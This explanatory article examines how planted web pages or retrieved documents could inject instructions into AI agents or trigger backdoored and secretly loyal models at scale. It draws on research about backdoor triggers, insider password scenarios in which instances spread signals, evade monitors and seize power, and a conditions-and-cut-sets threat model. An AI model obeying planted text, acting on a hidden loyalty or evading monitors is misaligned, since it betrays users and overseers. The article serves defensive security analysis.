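# Planted web and retrieval content as a way to signal many AI agents at once

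## How text on a web page can activate an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it fetch web pages, read files and take actions such as sending a message or placing an order. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, and some of it is planted text, which someone puts in a page, document or dataset so that AI systems will read it. The aim is usually to mislead an agent whose underlying model is sound.

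A different problem arises if someone has already tampered with a widely used model, hiding a disposition that stays dormant until a signal arrives. This actor cannot directly contact the model's running copies (its instances), which are working in other people's sessions. But many instances read the web, so the actor could broadcast the signal to them by planting text on a page they happen to read.

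### From a question to a page in the context

A user who wants a quiet kettle might ask an agent to compare three. The agent's language model cannot browse by itself. It produces text, and when that text is a tool request, the surrounding software, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result as more text.

Anthropic's documentation page *Web fetch tool* describes how the company's Claude models read web pages. Claude runs a search, picks the most promising results and requests the full text of a page. The tool retrieves the page, extracting the text if it is a PDF. Some versions let the model write code that filters the page down to the relevant parts, and a developer can set a length at which the tool cuts the text off. The remaining text enters the context, which is all the text a model has available when it produces its next output. An average page is about 2,500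 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The model then answers the user or makes another tool request.

Claude can fetch only URLs that have already appeared in the conversation, from the user or in earlier tool results, so it can't fetch a planted page until one of them supplies the address. The fetch tool also caches pages, so an instance may read an older version than the one now online.

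Agents receive web pages in different forms. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four common ones: plain text with the markup stripped out, the page's HTML code, the server's raw response, and a snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. A page's code can contain text that human visitors never see. The HTML preserves evidence that this text was hidden, but stripping out the markup removes that evidence, so a hidden sentence looks like any other sentence in the article.

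Planted text can also reach an agent from sources other than the web. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software looks up documents, often an organization's own files, and places the best matches in the context before the model answers. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that an attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and agent, only the ability to place content somewhere the agent will look. By contrast, a direct prompt reaches only the session in which a person types it.

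Places to plant text differ in who can write there and who will read it. A website's operator can add text to it, and often so can anyone who posts a listing or comment, and any agent on the internet may fetch it. A private document store is harder to get text into, though a shared file or an incoming email might work, and only agents with access to the store will read the text. People download copies of public datasets, so a planted record can end up in many stores at once, and the planter can't edit or withdraw those copies.

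### Why a page can act as an instruction

By now the kettle agent's context holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, a review page and the agent's own notes. These deserve very different amounts of trust, but nothing in the architecture separates instructions from data. The software joins them into a single sequence of tokens, and the same layers of the network process the whole sequence (Gupta and Tembey, 2026, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*).

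Older software can separate commands from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types something into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can fully prevent this because a database engine handles commands and stored values differently, so they can force any input to count as a value. A language model has no such separation and predicts the next token from all the text so far. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, the request and the hidden line both influence the same prediction. David C concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and should limit what a model can do if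 an injection succeeds.

Developers use role tags to mark which text comes from the developer, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning, and training teaches models to treat tool output as information and never as orders. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity reflects these tags. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that the tag was the only thing it could learn. When they ran the probe on a conversation about gardening, the style of the text outweighed the tags. The probe identified the model's reasoning as reasoning with an average score of 85% under the correct tags, 83% with every tag removed, and 85% with the entire conversation tagged as user text.

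The same thing happens with commands on web pages. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% for the injected texts that registered least as user speech to 70% for those that registered most. Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when someone places instructions in outside content and a model follows them as if its user had given them.

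*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that training agents to ignore all guidance in pages would prevent too much useful behavior. An agent that follows a link, or learns to use an unfamiliar programming interface from its documentation, is following new instructions that it found in data. The kettle agent, for example, has to act on a note that the noise measurements are on the next page. Agents therefore need to identify the instructions in the data and decide which to follow, which is much harder than ignoring them all.

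### Implants and triggers

All of this applies to models nobody has tampered with. An implant is a concealed disposition that changes a model's behavior under some condition. It can be in the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) or in stored state such as a memory file. The text or circumstance that activates an implant is its trigger. An implant that links a fixed trigger to a behavior chosen in advance is a backdoor.

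*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a model that answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The backdoored version does the same unless a certain short phrase comes before the question, in which case it agrees with whatever the user suggested. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the model does what the attacker wanted, and for a working backdoor it is close to 100% when the phrase is present. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers without the phrase, and in Khilar's models it stays at about 88%, the same as before the backdoor was added. Ordinary answers don't reveal the phrase, so an auditor testing the model would have to guess it, and the vocabulary alone has about fifty thousand tokens.

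Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes the general structure as a policy with two branches, which in condensed notation is:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{hidden}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 1 \\ \pi_{\text{normal}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the action, and $s$ is everything the action may depend on: the current conversation, the environment, memory and the harness state. $T$ equals 1 when the trigger condition holds. Retrieved documents are part of the environment, so a page can switch the model to the hidden branch even when the user's request is normal.

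The implant and the trigger are separate things, and treating them as one causes much confusion. A trigger phrase has no special effect on a model without the implant. Matsuoka says only that it "may do nothing", which is fair because the text can also contain an ordinary instruction. An implant may stay inert forever if its trigger never arrives. The two can even come from different people, because someone who had no part in building an implant may discover what sets it off.

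An implant in a model's weights is copied along with the model and remains after every session ends, whereas text from a web page normally disappears with the context unless the agent saves it somewhere. A broadcast could therefore take little effort in principle, because the difficult part, the implant, is already in every copy and the page only has to supply the signal.

A secret loyalty is an implant that makes a model advance the interests of a particular actor, the hidden principal, without disclosing it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* contrasts secret loyalties with overt ones, such as a directive in a company's published specification for its model, which critics and regulators can read and contest.

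Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, place backdoors and secret loyalties on one spectrum, from a fixed trigger with a fixed behavior to loyalties with broad triggers and broad behavior. They count a disposition only if the untampered model lacks it. They built three models with a narrow loyalty to one politician, which was meant to activate in a type of situation rather than on a set phrase. The situation was a user with extreme views that would benefit the politician if the user acted on them. The models showed the loyal behavior about 70% of the time in test conversations with such a user, and at most once in 40 conversations without one. A fixed-trigger backdoor trained under matched conditions activated nearly 100% of the time. So a model can respond selectively to a situation, though a set phrase was more reliable in this experiment. The situation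 arose in the users' own messages, so the result does not establish that a web page would work as well.

### One review page, three cases

In the kettle example, kettle A suits the user best, but the agent opens a review page and then recommends kettle B. Text on that page could have caused this in three different ways.

In **case 1**, a clean model (one nobody has tampered with) obeys an instruction it finds in a page. The review contains a sentence asking AI assistants to rank kettle B first. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes the same attack with an apartment listing written to be recommended regardless of what the user asked for.

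Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* Their seller controls only the content attached to its own product and knows nothing about the user. The seller's text is written in advance and is the same for every user, and the agent adds personal reasons for buying from the user's notes and history. GPT-5 was the assistant, and six models, including GPT-5, played the users in place of real shoppers. Acceptance of the seller's product rose in all 18 combinations of test environment and simulated user, with an average gain of 34 to 77 percentage points, depending on the environment. Instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected from live pages were far less effective, with compliance of at most 8%, probably in part because many demanded something unrelated to the task, such as a string of random numbers. Gupta and Tembey stress that an instruction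 can be present in a model's context without the model complying with it.

**In the second case, the page contains the trigger for a backdoored model.** The review includes a phrase that means nothing to a shopper or to a clean model. When the backdoored model reads the phrase, it recommends kettle B, because whoever built the backdoor set that response in advance. *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025) describes a backdoored agent for WebShop, a simulated online store. The agent picks the most expensive item once it has seen every part of a multi-part trigger. The researchers also counted how often it misbehaved after seeing only some of the parts.

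The phrase may also appear beside an instruction. It then works as a kind of password that makes the backdoored model obey the instruction, which it would otherwise have treated as data. This lets the hidden principal wait until the day of planting to choose the action, but it also puts a readable command on the page that a filter could catch.

**Case 3: a secretly loyal model takes ordinary-looking text as a cue and chooses its own action.** Suppose the hidden principal owns the company that makes kettle B, and the review mentions in passing that the company has had a poor year, as any journalist might. The loyal model treats this as an occasion to help. It might recommend kettle B outright or dwell on the one fault of kettle A. If the user has already tried all three kettles, it might do nothing, because a slanted answer would stand out. Nobody specified "recommend kettle B", either on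 the page or when building the implant. This flexibility makes activation less precise, because the same remark will turn up in articles that the principal did not plant, and the implant activates falsely if it fires on one of those. The models that Lamerton and Roger built are fairly close to this case, but they carry out one trained type of behavior rather than choosing among several.

From the outside all three look the same. An agent read a review and recommended the wrong kettle. Matsuoka makes this point about agent compromises generally: a backdoor in the weights, an implant in stored state and a hijacked clean model can leave identical records of tool use, yet they call for different evidence and different repairs. Taking down the page ends the trouble in case 1. In cases 2 and 3 the implant is still there afterwards, waiting for another page. Some simple comparisons should help to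 tell the cases apart:

| Case | A clean model reads the same page | Someone rewords the text but keeps its meaning | Who chose the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean model, instruction in the page | It may obey too | It may still obey | The author of the planted text |
| 2. Backdoored model, trigger alone | No effect | A set phrase stops working | The builder of the backdoor |
| 2. Backdoored model, trigger beside an instruction | It may obey the instruction, but the trigger adds nothing | A set phrase stops working as a password | The author of the planted text |
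| 3. Secretly loyal model, ordinary-looking cue | No hidden favoritism | The cue probably still works | The model |

The rewording test is the weakest of these. Matsuoka's list of possible triggers includes combinations of two or three topics, and a backdoor with that kind of trigger would still activate after the text was reworded, much as a loyalty would. In that case, the model's choice of action is a better guide. Over many pages, a backdoor should keep producing the same behavior, while a loyal model's behavior should shift with whatever would help its principal. Both tests work only if the investigator knows which sentence on the page mattered, and comparing against a clean model requires an untampered copy of the same model, which a user or an outside auditor often won't have.

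## Threat models: what must hold for one text to move many agents

A hidden principal gains little from one wrong kettle recommendation. Planting a trigger is worthwhile only if many instances carry the implant, read the text and can then do something useful to the principal. Several analyses from 2026 explain how this might happen, but in most of them the signal travels through a channel other than the open web.

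### Where a web trigger fits

Kwon and colleagues defined secret loyalties in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* and sort them along two axes, described in their summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026). Activation breadth is the range of conditions that activate the loyalty, from a specific token, password or signal in the environment to the model assessing every interaction for a chance to help its principal. Action breadth ranges from one action fixed in advance, such as inserting a particular vulnerability into code, to whatever the model judges would help most.

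A trigger on a web page is a signal in the environment, so it belongs at the narrow end of the activation axis. It doesn't limit the range of actions the model can take once triggered. The backdoored kettle agent is narrow on both axes, but a password could switch on a model that then decides for itself what to do. The remark about the kettle maker's poor year lies further along the activation axis. At the far end, the model decides for itself when to act, so a planted page plays no part.

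A narrow trigger lets the principal choose when the model acts and seldom fires by accident, but someone has to deliver it. If the model instead looks for its own opportunities to act, no one has to deliver a trigger, but the principal loses control over the timing.

### Scenarios that rely on insiders

Tom Davidson's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which the research group Forethought presents as a rough note, describes a password that activates a model with broad judgment and a dormant loyalty. In his scenario, an AI company has used this model to automate nearly all of its AI research. An insider puts the password into the code base or the system prompt, the standing instructions that every instance receives. Instances that read it pass it on to the instances they work with, until most are active. They then tamper with the development of future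 models to make them loyal too, and the later models eventually seize power. Davidson expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic only once AI does AI research at the level of human experts.

Only the first step of this attack resembles planting a web page. Many agents read a code base, so a line in it works as planted text, but its author needs write access inside the company. The instances then spread the password themselves. A public page could replace the insider if the company's internal instances read the open web. The attack is most exposed to monitoring when an active instance writes the password somewhere other instances will read it, since a monitor could report it. Davidson partly addresses this with a variant in which the password removes the safety guardrails and makes the model obey whatever instructions follow. The attacker could use this variant to hijack the monitoring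 models as well, though that would presumably require the monitors to have the same backdoor.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack scenario set in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at top US technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers poison public code repositories, and a leading AI company trains a coding agent on them. The agent then adds subtle bugs whenever it detects signs of an American code base, such as naming styles that federal contractors use. The attackers don't have to plant this trigger in the targets' files because it is already there.

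The scenario includes a passphrase as a fallback, in case such a common trigger fires so often that the developer notices it in testing. Insiders at tens to hundreds of Western companies and agencies would add the passphrase to files or repositories there. Each placement requires an insider and reaches one organization's agents, but the attackers can choose exactly whom they affect. A public page needs no insider, but the planter has little control over who reads it.

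Banerjee and Aarne also suggest a backdoor that needs two triggers at once, for example an American code base and a company name that the developer's own tests would not contain. This keeps the backdoor dormant during testing and should also make accidental activation less likely. If each trigger appeared by chance in one text out of 10,000, and the two were independent, both would appear together in one out of 100 million. Real triggers are rarely independent (the names of American contractors appear mostly in American code), so the reduction in accidental activation would be smaller. A principal could also put one trigger on a public page and rely on the agent's surroundings for the other, so that the page activates only the instances in the right surroundings.

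### Six conditions and three routes

Matsuoka gives the fullest account of the conditions that must hold. Matsuoka calls the worst case Order 66, after the *Star Wars* story in which soldiers carry concealed implants and an openly transmitted order turns them against their commanders. The comparison fits a web broadcast because the signal can be public as long as the implant stays hidden.

In Matsuoka's example, a company runs the same agent on laptops, on build servers and for cloud administration. A popular add-on or shared memory record contains a dormant rule. Months later, a routine-looking email about an incident happens to combine the topics that activate the rule, and the agents retrieve the email automatically. Some agents can only draft text, but others have credentials to delete repositories and backups.

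Matsuoka breaks this down into six conditions that must always hold and four ways of reaching enough agents:

| Symbol | What must hold | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| $I$ | A hidden conditional rule is present | Verified models, add-ons and memory |
| $D$ | The rule survives until someone needs it | Replacing the model or rebuilding the memory that holds it |
| $T$ | Some observation activates it | Recognizing and removing the trigger |
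| $A$ | The harness lets the agent take an effective action | An authorization check outside the model |
| $W$ | Something important lies within reach of that action | Read-only storage, narrow credentials |
| $U$ | Detection, containment and recovery fail to limit the damage | Protected offline backups |
| $R_I$ | Ordinary distribution brings the implant to enough agents | Signed and verified releases |
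| $R_S$ | Seeding after release brings it to enough agents | Control over what agents write to lasting memory |
| $R_T$ | A broadcast brings the trigger to enough agents | Isolating the channels that carry triggers |
| $R_P$ | Agents pass the trigger or the rule to enough other agents | Isolating agents from one another |

With $\wedge$ for "and" and $\vee$ for "or", the common core and the three routes are:

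$$C = I \wedge D \wedge T \wedge A \wedge W \wedge U$$

$$Q_{\text{pre}} = C \wedge R_I \wedge R_T, \qquad Q_{\text{seed}} = C \wedge R_S \wedge R_T, \qquad Q_{\text{worm}} = C \wedge R_P$$

$$\Omega_{66} = Q_{\text{pre}} \vee Q_{\text{seed}} \vee Q_{\text{worm}}$$

On the pre-positioned route, $Q_{\text{pre}}$, a widely used model or add-on spreads the implant, and a later broadcast supplies the trigger. A hidden principal who has tampered with a popular model could use this route. On the seeding route, clean agents pick up a dormant rule from shared memory or retrieved content after release, and a separate text activates it later. Both texts could come from web pages. Splitting them makes each look less suspicious, and replacing the model doesn't remove the rule, because the rule is stored in the agents' memory.

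The worm route, $Q_{\text{worm}}$, needs at least one initial carrier but no broadcast. Davidson's scenario belongs here because the instances spread the password themselves, even though the implant is already in the model's weights. Banerjee and Aarne's passphrase follows the pre-positioned route, with insiders delivering the trigger to one organization at a time.

These are yes-or-no conditions, and Matsuoka warns against multiplying them as if they were probabilities. Each $R$ means reaching enough agents to produce the outcome in question. The conditions must also hold in the same agent instances, which is easy to miss from the notation. Nothing happens if half of a company's agents carry the implant and only the other half read the page.

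### Which defenses close every route

A cut set is a group of conditions whose removal blocks all three routes. It is minimal if putting any member back reopens at least one. Matsuoka derives these:

$$\{I\},\ \{D\},\ \{T\},\ \{A\},\ \{W\},\ \{U\},\ \{R_T, R_P\},\ \{R_I, R_S, R_P\}$$

Every route contains the whole core, so removing any one of the six core conditions stops them all. If the core stays intact, a defender has to cut reach. Blocking broadcasts, for example with a perfect filter for web triggers, stops the pre-positioned and seeding routes, since both contain $R_T$, but the defender must also block spread between agents to stop the worm route. A defender who can't block broadcasts has to stop the implant from arriving, both by release and by later seeding, and also block spread between agents.

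Some of these cuts are much easier to enforce than others. Removing $I$, $D$ or $T$ requires determining whether a model or a text conceals something, which current methods can't do reliably. But software outside the model can consistently enforce ordinary permissions, such as whether an agent may delete a backup. Matsuoka therefore favors controls on what agents can do, which work even if nobody finds the implant.

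That advice suits the destructive attack Matsuoka analyzes, but it works less well against secret favoritism. An agent that recommends kettle B is doing something its user has authorized, so there is no forbidden action for a permission check to stop. Matsuoka's comparison of deployments supports this, because a chat-only model with no tools can't delete anything but can still give manipulated answers. If the principal wants slanted advice given to millions of people, $A$ and $W$ hold almost automatically and backups are of little use, which leaves the defender with the cuts that are hardest to enforce.

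### A broadcast is a push from outside

It is tempting to picture a trigger spreading through a population of agents like a disease. Matsuoka models contagion with a matrix $B$, in which $B_{ij}$ is the expected number of agents of type $j$ that one active carrier of type $i$ newly compromises before someone removes it. The example has two types: networked agents that write to shared memory ($N$) and more isolated agents that read some of what the first type produces ($S$). The values are invented for illustration:

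$$B_{\text{baseline}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.40 \\ 0.55 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_{\text{controlled}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.35 & 0.08 \\ 0.10 & 0.12 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the baseline case, a carrier of either type produces fewer than one new carrier of its own type, so neither type could sustain the spread alone. But $N$ and $S$ also infect each other. The spectral radius $\rho(B)$, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, measures growth with this cross-infection included. It is 1.092 in the baseline case, so early spread sustains itself. Isolation and faster cleanup reduce it to 0.381, and the spread dies out.

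A broadcast isn't an entry in this matrix. A page that 1,000 agents read activates them directly, and none of them caught anything from another agent, which is why Matsuoka calls a broadcast external forcing. The distinction has practical consequences. Suppose the 1,000 are all of type $N$ and then pass the trigger on at the controlled rates. With $f = (1000, 0)$ for the initial push and $\mathbb{1}$ for the identity matrix, the expected total over all generations is:

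$$f + fB + fB^2 + \dots = f(\mathbb{1} - B)^{-1} \approx (1560,\ 142)$$

That makes about 1,700 activations. Isolating the agents completely would prevent about 700 of them and leave the original 1,000. A company could reduce its spectral radius to nearly zero and still be fully exposed to a page that all its agents read. But a broadcast doesn't grow by itself and stops when no new instances read the page, whereas a worm with $\rho(B)$ above 1 can spread from a handful of carriers.

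### Evidence for the parts and for the whole

Researchers have built most of the pieces separately, in experiments that later sections describe. Matsuoka's rule is that evidence for each step shows only that the step is feasible, not that the whole chain has occurred or that the steps would work equally well when joined. One experiment might put the trigger in the user's message, another might measure whether a page gets retrieved, and a third might use a different model with broader permissions. Their success rates describe different systems, so multiplying them wouldn't give the success rate of any real attack. Likewise, several real incidents that each cover part of a route don't show that any attack has completed the whole route.

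By this standard, Matsuoka found no publicly documented case of the complete chain in the evidence reviewed up to 5 August 2026. Matsuoka also found no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of any released model. Matsuoka limits both findings to the reviewed public record, so private or undiscovered cases could exist.

Banerjee and Aarne seem to contradict the finding about released models. They report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public repositories that its developer used for training, after which users could bypass its safety guardrails. A working demonstration may not be what Matsuoka means by forensic confirmation. Even if the report is accurate, the case covers only the implant and its activation by users, with no hidden principal and no broadcast to agents.

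### Moving many agents without an implant

One text might also move many clean agents in the same direction simply because they run on similar models. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) calls content designed to do this a systemic trap. One kind, the congestion trap, broadcasts news of something scarce and desirable, such as an underpriced stock, so that similar agents rush for it at once. In another, tacit collusion, a public signal lets pricing agents coordinate without communicating with each other. A third kind splits a harmful text into innocent-looking fragments that become a working trigger only after several agents combine what they have read.

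Franklin and colleagues describe systemic traps as more theoretical than attacks on single agents, with only preliminary evidence so far. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, Franklin sounded more confident on X, writing that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. Both can be true, since a proof of concept with a few agents is weak evidence of what would happen in a large deployed population.

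For a hidden principal, these traps are easier to use than a backdoor because they require no tampering with any model, but they are less precise. A congestion trap appeals to preferences the agents already have, so it can't easily make them favor one obscure company, and any model with the same preferences may respond. A backdoor can attach almost any behavior to a text that other models ignore.

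### Does a hidden principal need the web?

An insider at an AI company usually has more direct access. Forethought suggests that, unless companies reliably prevent it, the easiest way to get a secretly loyal AI is probably to replace a widely deployed model with one the attacker has fine-tuned or prompted to be loyal. This could be much easier than poisoning training data, and Davidson suspects that frontier companies were still vulnerable to it in January 2026. *Secretly loyal AIs* also lists tampering with the system prompt, and rates a disguised loyalty clause as much more plausible than a plainly worded one.

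An insider who swaps the model can install a loyalty but may still need a way to signal it later. An insider who changes the system prompt can both install the loyalty and send the signal. The change reaches every instance that receives the prompt, at a time the insider chooses, and doesn't depend on which agents read a particular page. An insider who can still change the prompt when the signal is needed has little use for a web trigger.

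This objection holds only if the insider's access lasts. Someone who poisoned a training run may have changed jobs by the time the signal is due. The better-defended companies in Davidson's note prevent anyone from swapping a deployed model's weights or prompt. That would block the direct routes, but a password planted during training would remain. When a model's weights are public, thousands of organizations run it with their own system prompts, so no single insider can reach all the copies.

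Dave Banerjee argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model acquires bad goals without anyone intending it. Two of the arguments are much weaker against a web trigger. The first is that defenders can monitor what humans write to the automated AI researchers that would install the loyalty. This may catch the installation, but activation through a web page involves no such message. The second is that there are only about 25 high-priority principals, or 500 to 2,000 counting all relevant insiders, so auditors can test a model for loyalty to each. A model that stays neutral until it reads a password could pass all of those tests. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* concedes that passwords make this approach less favorable, though audits during deployment would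 help.

Other advantages hold up better. A single principal is unlikely to have compromised every leading AI company, so a user can give the same task to models from several companies and look for discrepancies. This should expose a slanted kettle comparison, whatever page caused it. Banerjee doesn't expect this check to last, because one company will more likely than not pull far ahead of the rest. Tracing a loyalty to its principal also makes a second attempt much harder, and a planted page could help investigators trace it. Finally, Banerjee considers it possible, but not necessarily likely, that the procedure for installing a loyalty would reveal how to detect one.

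Banerjee also notes that developers can deploy an AI without unmonitored channels, such as private notes or unlogged messages to other agents. That would hamper the password-passing in Davidson's scenario. It would do less against a broadcast, because an agent that does research has to read pages, and a monitor can record a whole page without recognizing which words carry the signal.

The most basic objection is that a sufficiently capable loyal model needs no signal, because it can read ordinary news about its principal and judge when to help. Banerjee expects its best strategy to be behaving well for a long time and passing its loyalty on to successor models, which requires no planted page. If principals can build such models, most of the case for web triggers disappears.

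Attackers may not yet be able to train a model to judge for itself when to act. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, researchers have shown that narrow loyalties are feasible, but whether current methods can produce broad ones is an open question. A password also helps with concealment. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that a model constantly weighing whether to act may leave traces of that reasoning even when it decides not to, and auditors could look for those traces before release. If the model waits for a password, the traces may not appear until the password does. A shared signal also helps with timing. Instances that each judge the moment for themselves will act at different times, which is fine for slanting recommendations but a problem for anything that only works if many act together.

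### Which principals would use it

Among possible principals, Banerjee worries most about the leaders of AI companies and state actors with covert access to those companies. As long as they keep that access, they also need planted web content least. An executive who can override security controls can change a system prompt, and a state with people inside its target organizations can place a passphrase exactly where it wants.

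The web route matters more to principals who could influence a model once but can't reach it afterwards. These include a former employee who tampered with a training run and a state that poisoned public training data from outside, although Banerjee and Aarne note that the state can't tell in advance whether the poisoned data will survive filtering or have the intended effect. The clearest case may be someone who publishes a backdoored version of an open-weight model. Other people download it and run it on their own machines, so the publisher may be able to reach their agents only through text the agents happen to read.

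Terrorist groups also lack inside access, and Banerjee and Aarne expect them to manage only crude poisoning of public datasets, so these groups are less likely to have a working implant to activate. Banerjee and Aarne don't consider financially motivated criminals leading candidates, because ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort.

A public trigger is also risky for whoever uses it. Matsuoka points out that a trigger works for anyone who learns it, on every deployment of the affected model, and that defenders or rival attackers may reconstruct it. Posting it on the web exposes it to both groups. A rival could then copy the text to other pages, and the original principal could not stop the agents from responding.

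## Reach compared with direct prompts

Despite this exposure, a public page has greater reach than a direct prompt, because it can activate an instance in every session that reads it, while a direct prompt activates only one. Multiplying a few quantities gives a rough estimate of the expected number of activations.

### Counting activations

Let $N$ be the number of sessions that fetch the page and $m$ the share of them running the affected model. Let $x$ be the chance that the planted text survives extraction, the step in which software turns the page into text for the model, and $p$ the chance that the trigger fires once the model has read it. The expected number of activations is:

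$$A = N \times m \times x \times p$$

Many of the activated agents can't do much because they lack consequential permissions, such as authority to spend money or delete files. If $c$ is the share that have such permissions, the number of activations that matter is $A \times c$. Slanted advice needs no special permissions, so for that $c$ is effectively 1.

Suppose that 200,000 sessions fetch a page, 30% of them run the affected model, the text survives extraction 60% of the time and the trigger fires 95% of the time. With these invented numbers:

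$$200{,}000 \times 0.3 \times 0.6 \times 0.95 = 34{,}200$$

If 5% of the activated agents have consequential permissions, 1,710 activations matter.

The principal could instead plant an ordinary instruction and hope that clean models obey it. This needs no implant, so $m$ drops out, and a compliance rate $q$ replaces $p$. Khodayari and colleagues measured compliance of 0.2% to 1.1% when pages kept their structure, so 0.5% is a reasonable guess:

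$$200{,}000 \times 0.6 \times 0.005 = 600$$

About 30 of these agents would have consequential permissions. The trigger activates 57 times as many agents as the instruction moves. $N$ and $x$ affect both totals equally, so the comparison depends on whether $m \times p$ is larger than $q$. Here $m \times p$ is 28.5% and $q$ is 0.5%.

The plain instruction gets more agents to act than the trigger does if fewer than about 0.53% of the page's readers run the backdoored model. That is a problem for someone who publishes a backdoored version of an open-weight model, because its copies may account for very few of the sessions that read any one page.

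The implant also does worse than a direct prompt if clean models readily comply with the text. The product descriptions that Wang and colleagues tested raised acceptance among simulated shoppers by at least 34 percentage points on average. If real shoppers responded that strongly, a kettle maker would do better with a persuasive product page than with an implant in 30% of the agents.

A direct prompt reaches one agent ($N = 1$), which has the principal's own permissions. If the principal opened 1,000 accounts, they could activate 1,000 agents, but none would have access to anyone else's money or files. A direct prompt can confirm that a trigger works, but it can't signal other people's agents unless the principal persuades someone to paste the text into their own session.

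### Five ways to deliver a signal

| | Direct prompt | System prompt | Public page | Private document store | Passing between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number reached** | One session | Every session that receives the prompt | Anywhere from none to a great many | Sessions in one organization that retrieve the document | Dies out or keeps growing, depending on how well it spreads |
| **Whose permissions** | The attacker's own | Those of the product's users | Those of whoever's agent reads the page | Those of the organization's staff | Those of each agent along the way |
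| **Choice of target** | Exact, but only the attacker's own session | One product or company | Loose, by the page's subject | One organization, sometimes one team | Poor after the first agent |
| **Control of timing** | Immediate | Nearly immediate | Waits for sessions to read the page | Waits for a question that retrieves the document | Poor after the first agent |
| **Persistence** | Ends with the session | Until someone changes the prompt | As long as the page or a stored copy lasts | Until someone removes the document | As long as any carrier remains |
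| **Traces left** | The attacker's account and the provider's logs | Internal records of the change | Public text, web archives, the publishing account | Upload and edit records | Messages and shared files |
| **Recalling the signal** | Easy | Easy while access lasts | The page yes, stored copies no | Only with continued write access | Nearly impossible |

A system prompt does better than a public page on most rows but requires inside access. A public page's greatest weakness may be timing. If the 200,000 sessions are spread evenly over 30 days, the 34,200 activations would average 1,140 a day, or fewer than 50 an hour. Removing the page and its copies after three days would prevent 90% of them.

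A planted page is therefore a poor way to make many agents act at the same moment, even though they all respond to the same signal. It works better if the agents run for long periods and keep checking the same source, as a stock-trading agent might check the news. A date would synchronize the agents better, and Matsuoka includes time among the possible triggers. Every instance that knows the date gets that signal without reading a page, but the principal has to choose the date when building the implant.

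Stored copies make the timing even less precise. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put test pages on their own websites, asked commercial AI services about them and logged every request. The OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI APIs all answered one customer's question from a page fetched for another. When the researchers changed a page, OpenAI's service began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, while the other two gave outdated ones for a day or more. Google's service fetched the test pages again for every question.

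If a service has already stored a copy of a page, a trigger added to that page won't reach the service's users until the copy expires. Deleting a trigger from a page also doesn't remove it from copies already stored. When Chen and colleagues asked questions about 90 real homepages that change often, 7% of Anthropic's answers came from a copy more than a week old.

Shared copies also make $N$ hard to measure. A website's log can undercount readers, because it records fetches and a single fetch can supply any number of later sessions. It can also overcount them. xAI's fetcher, for example, sent a median of six requests per question, and its requests looked like those of ordinary browsers and came from more than a thousand networks. Neither the planter nor a website owner who finds planted text in a comment can tell from the log how many instances read it. The AI companies are much better placed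 to find out, because their systems handle the stored copies as well as the fetches.

### How much agents read

Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic to sites on the company's network is automated. PPC Land gives the company's figure for June 2026 as 57.4%.

But most of these machines aren't agents. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) sorts Cloudflare's crawler traffic by purpose. In June 2026, 52% of requests collected training data, and over 36% came from crawlers that mix training, search and agent use. That leaves less than 12% for everything else. A training crawler only downloads the page, so there is no model for the trigger to activate.

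Fetches made to answer a user's request grew more than 15-fold during 2025, according to Cloudflare, but from a small base. AI bots other than Google's accounted for 4.2% of requests for web pages that year. Chen and colleagues cite a mid-2025 measurement by Fastly, another company that delivers web pages, in which fetches for users made up about a fifth of AI bot traffic. Together, these figures suggest that a little under 1% of page requests came from AI systems working for a user. This estimate is very rough because the figures describe different networks and periods. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, which summarizes a report by the security company HUMAN, also describes agents as still a tiny percentage of traffic in 2025.

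The share has probably risen since then. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company DataDome measured a 41.5% increase in AI agent traffic in the third quarter of 2026.

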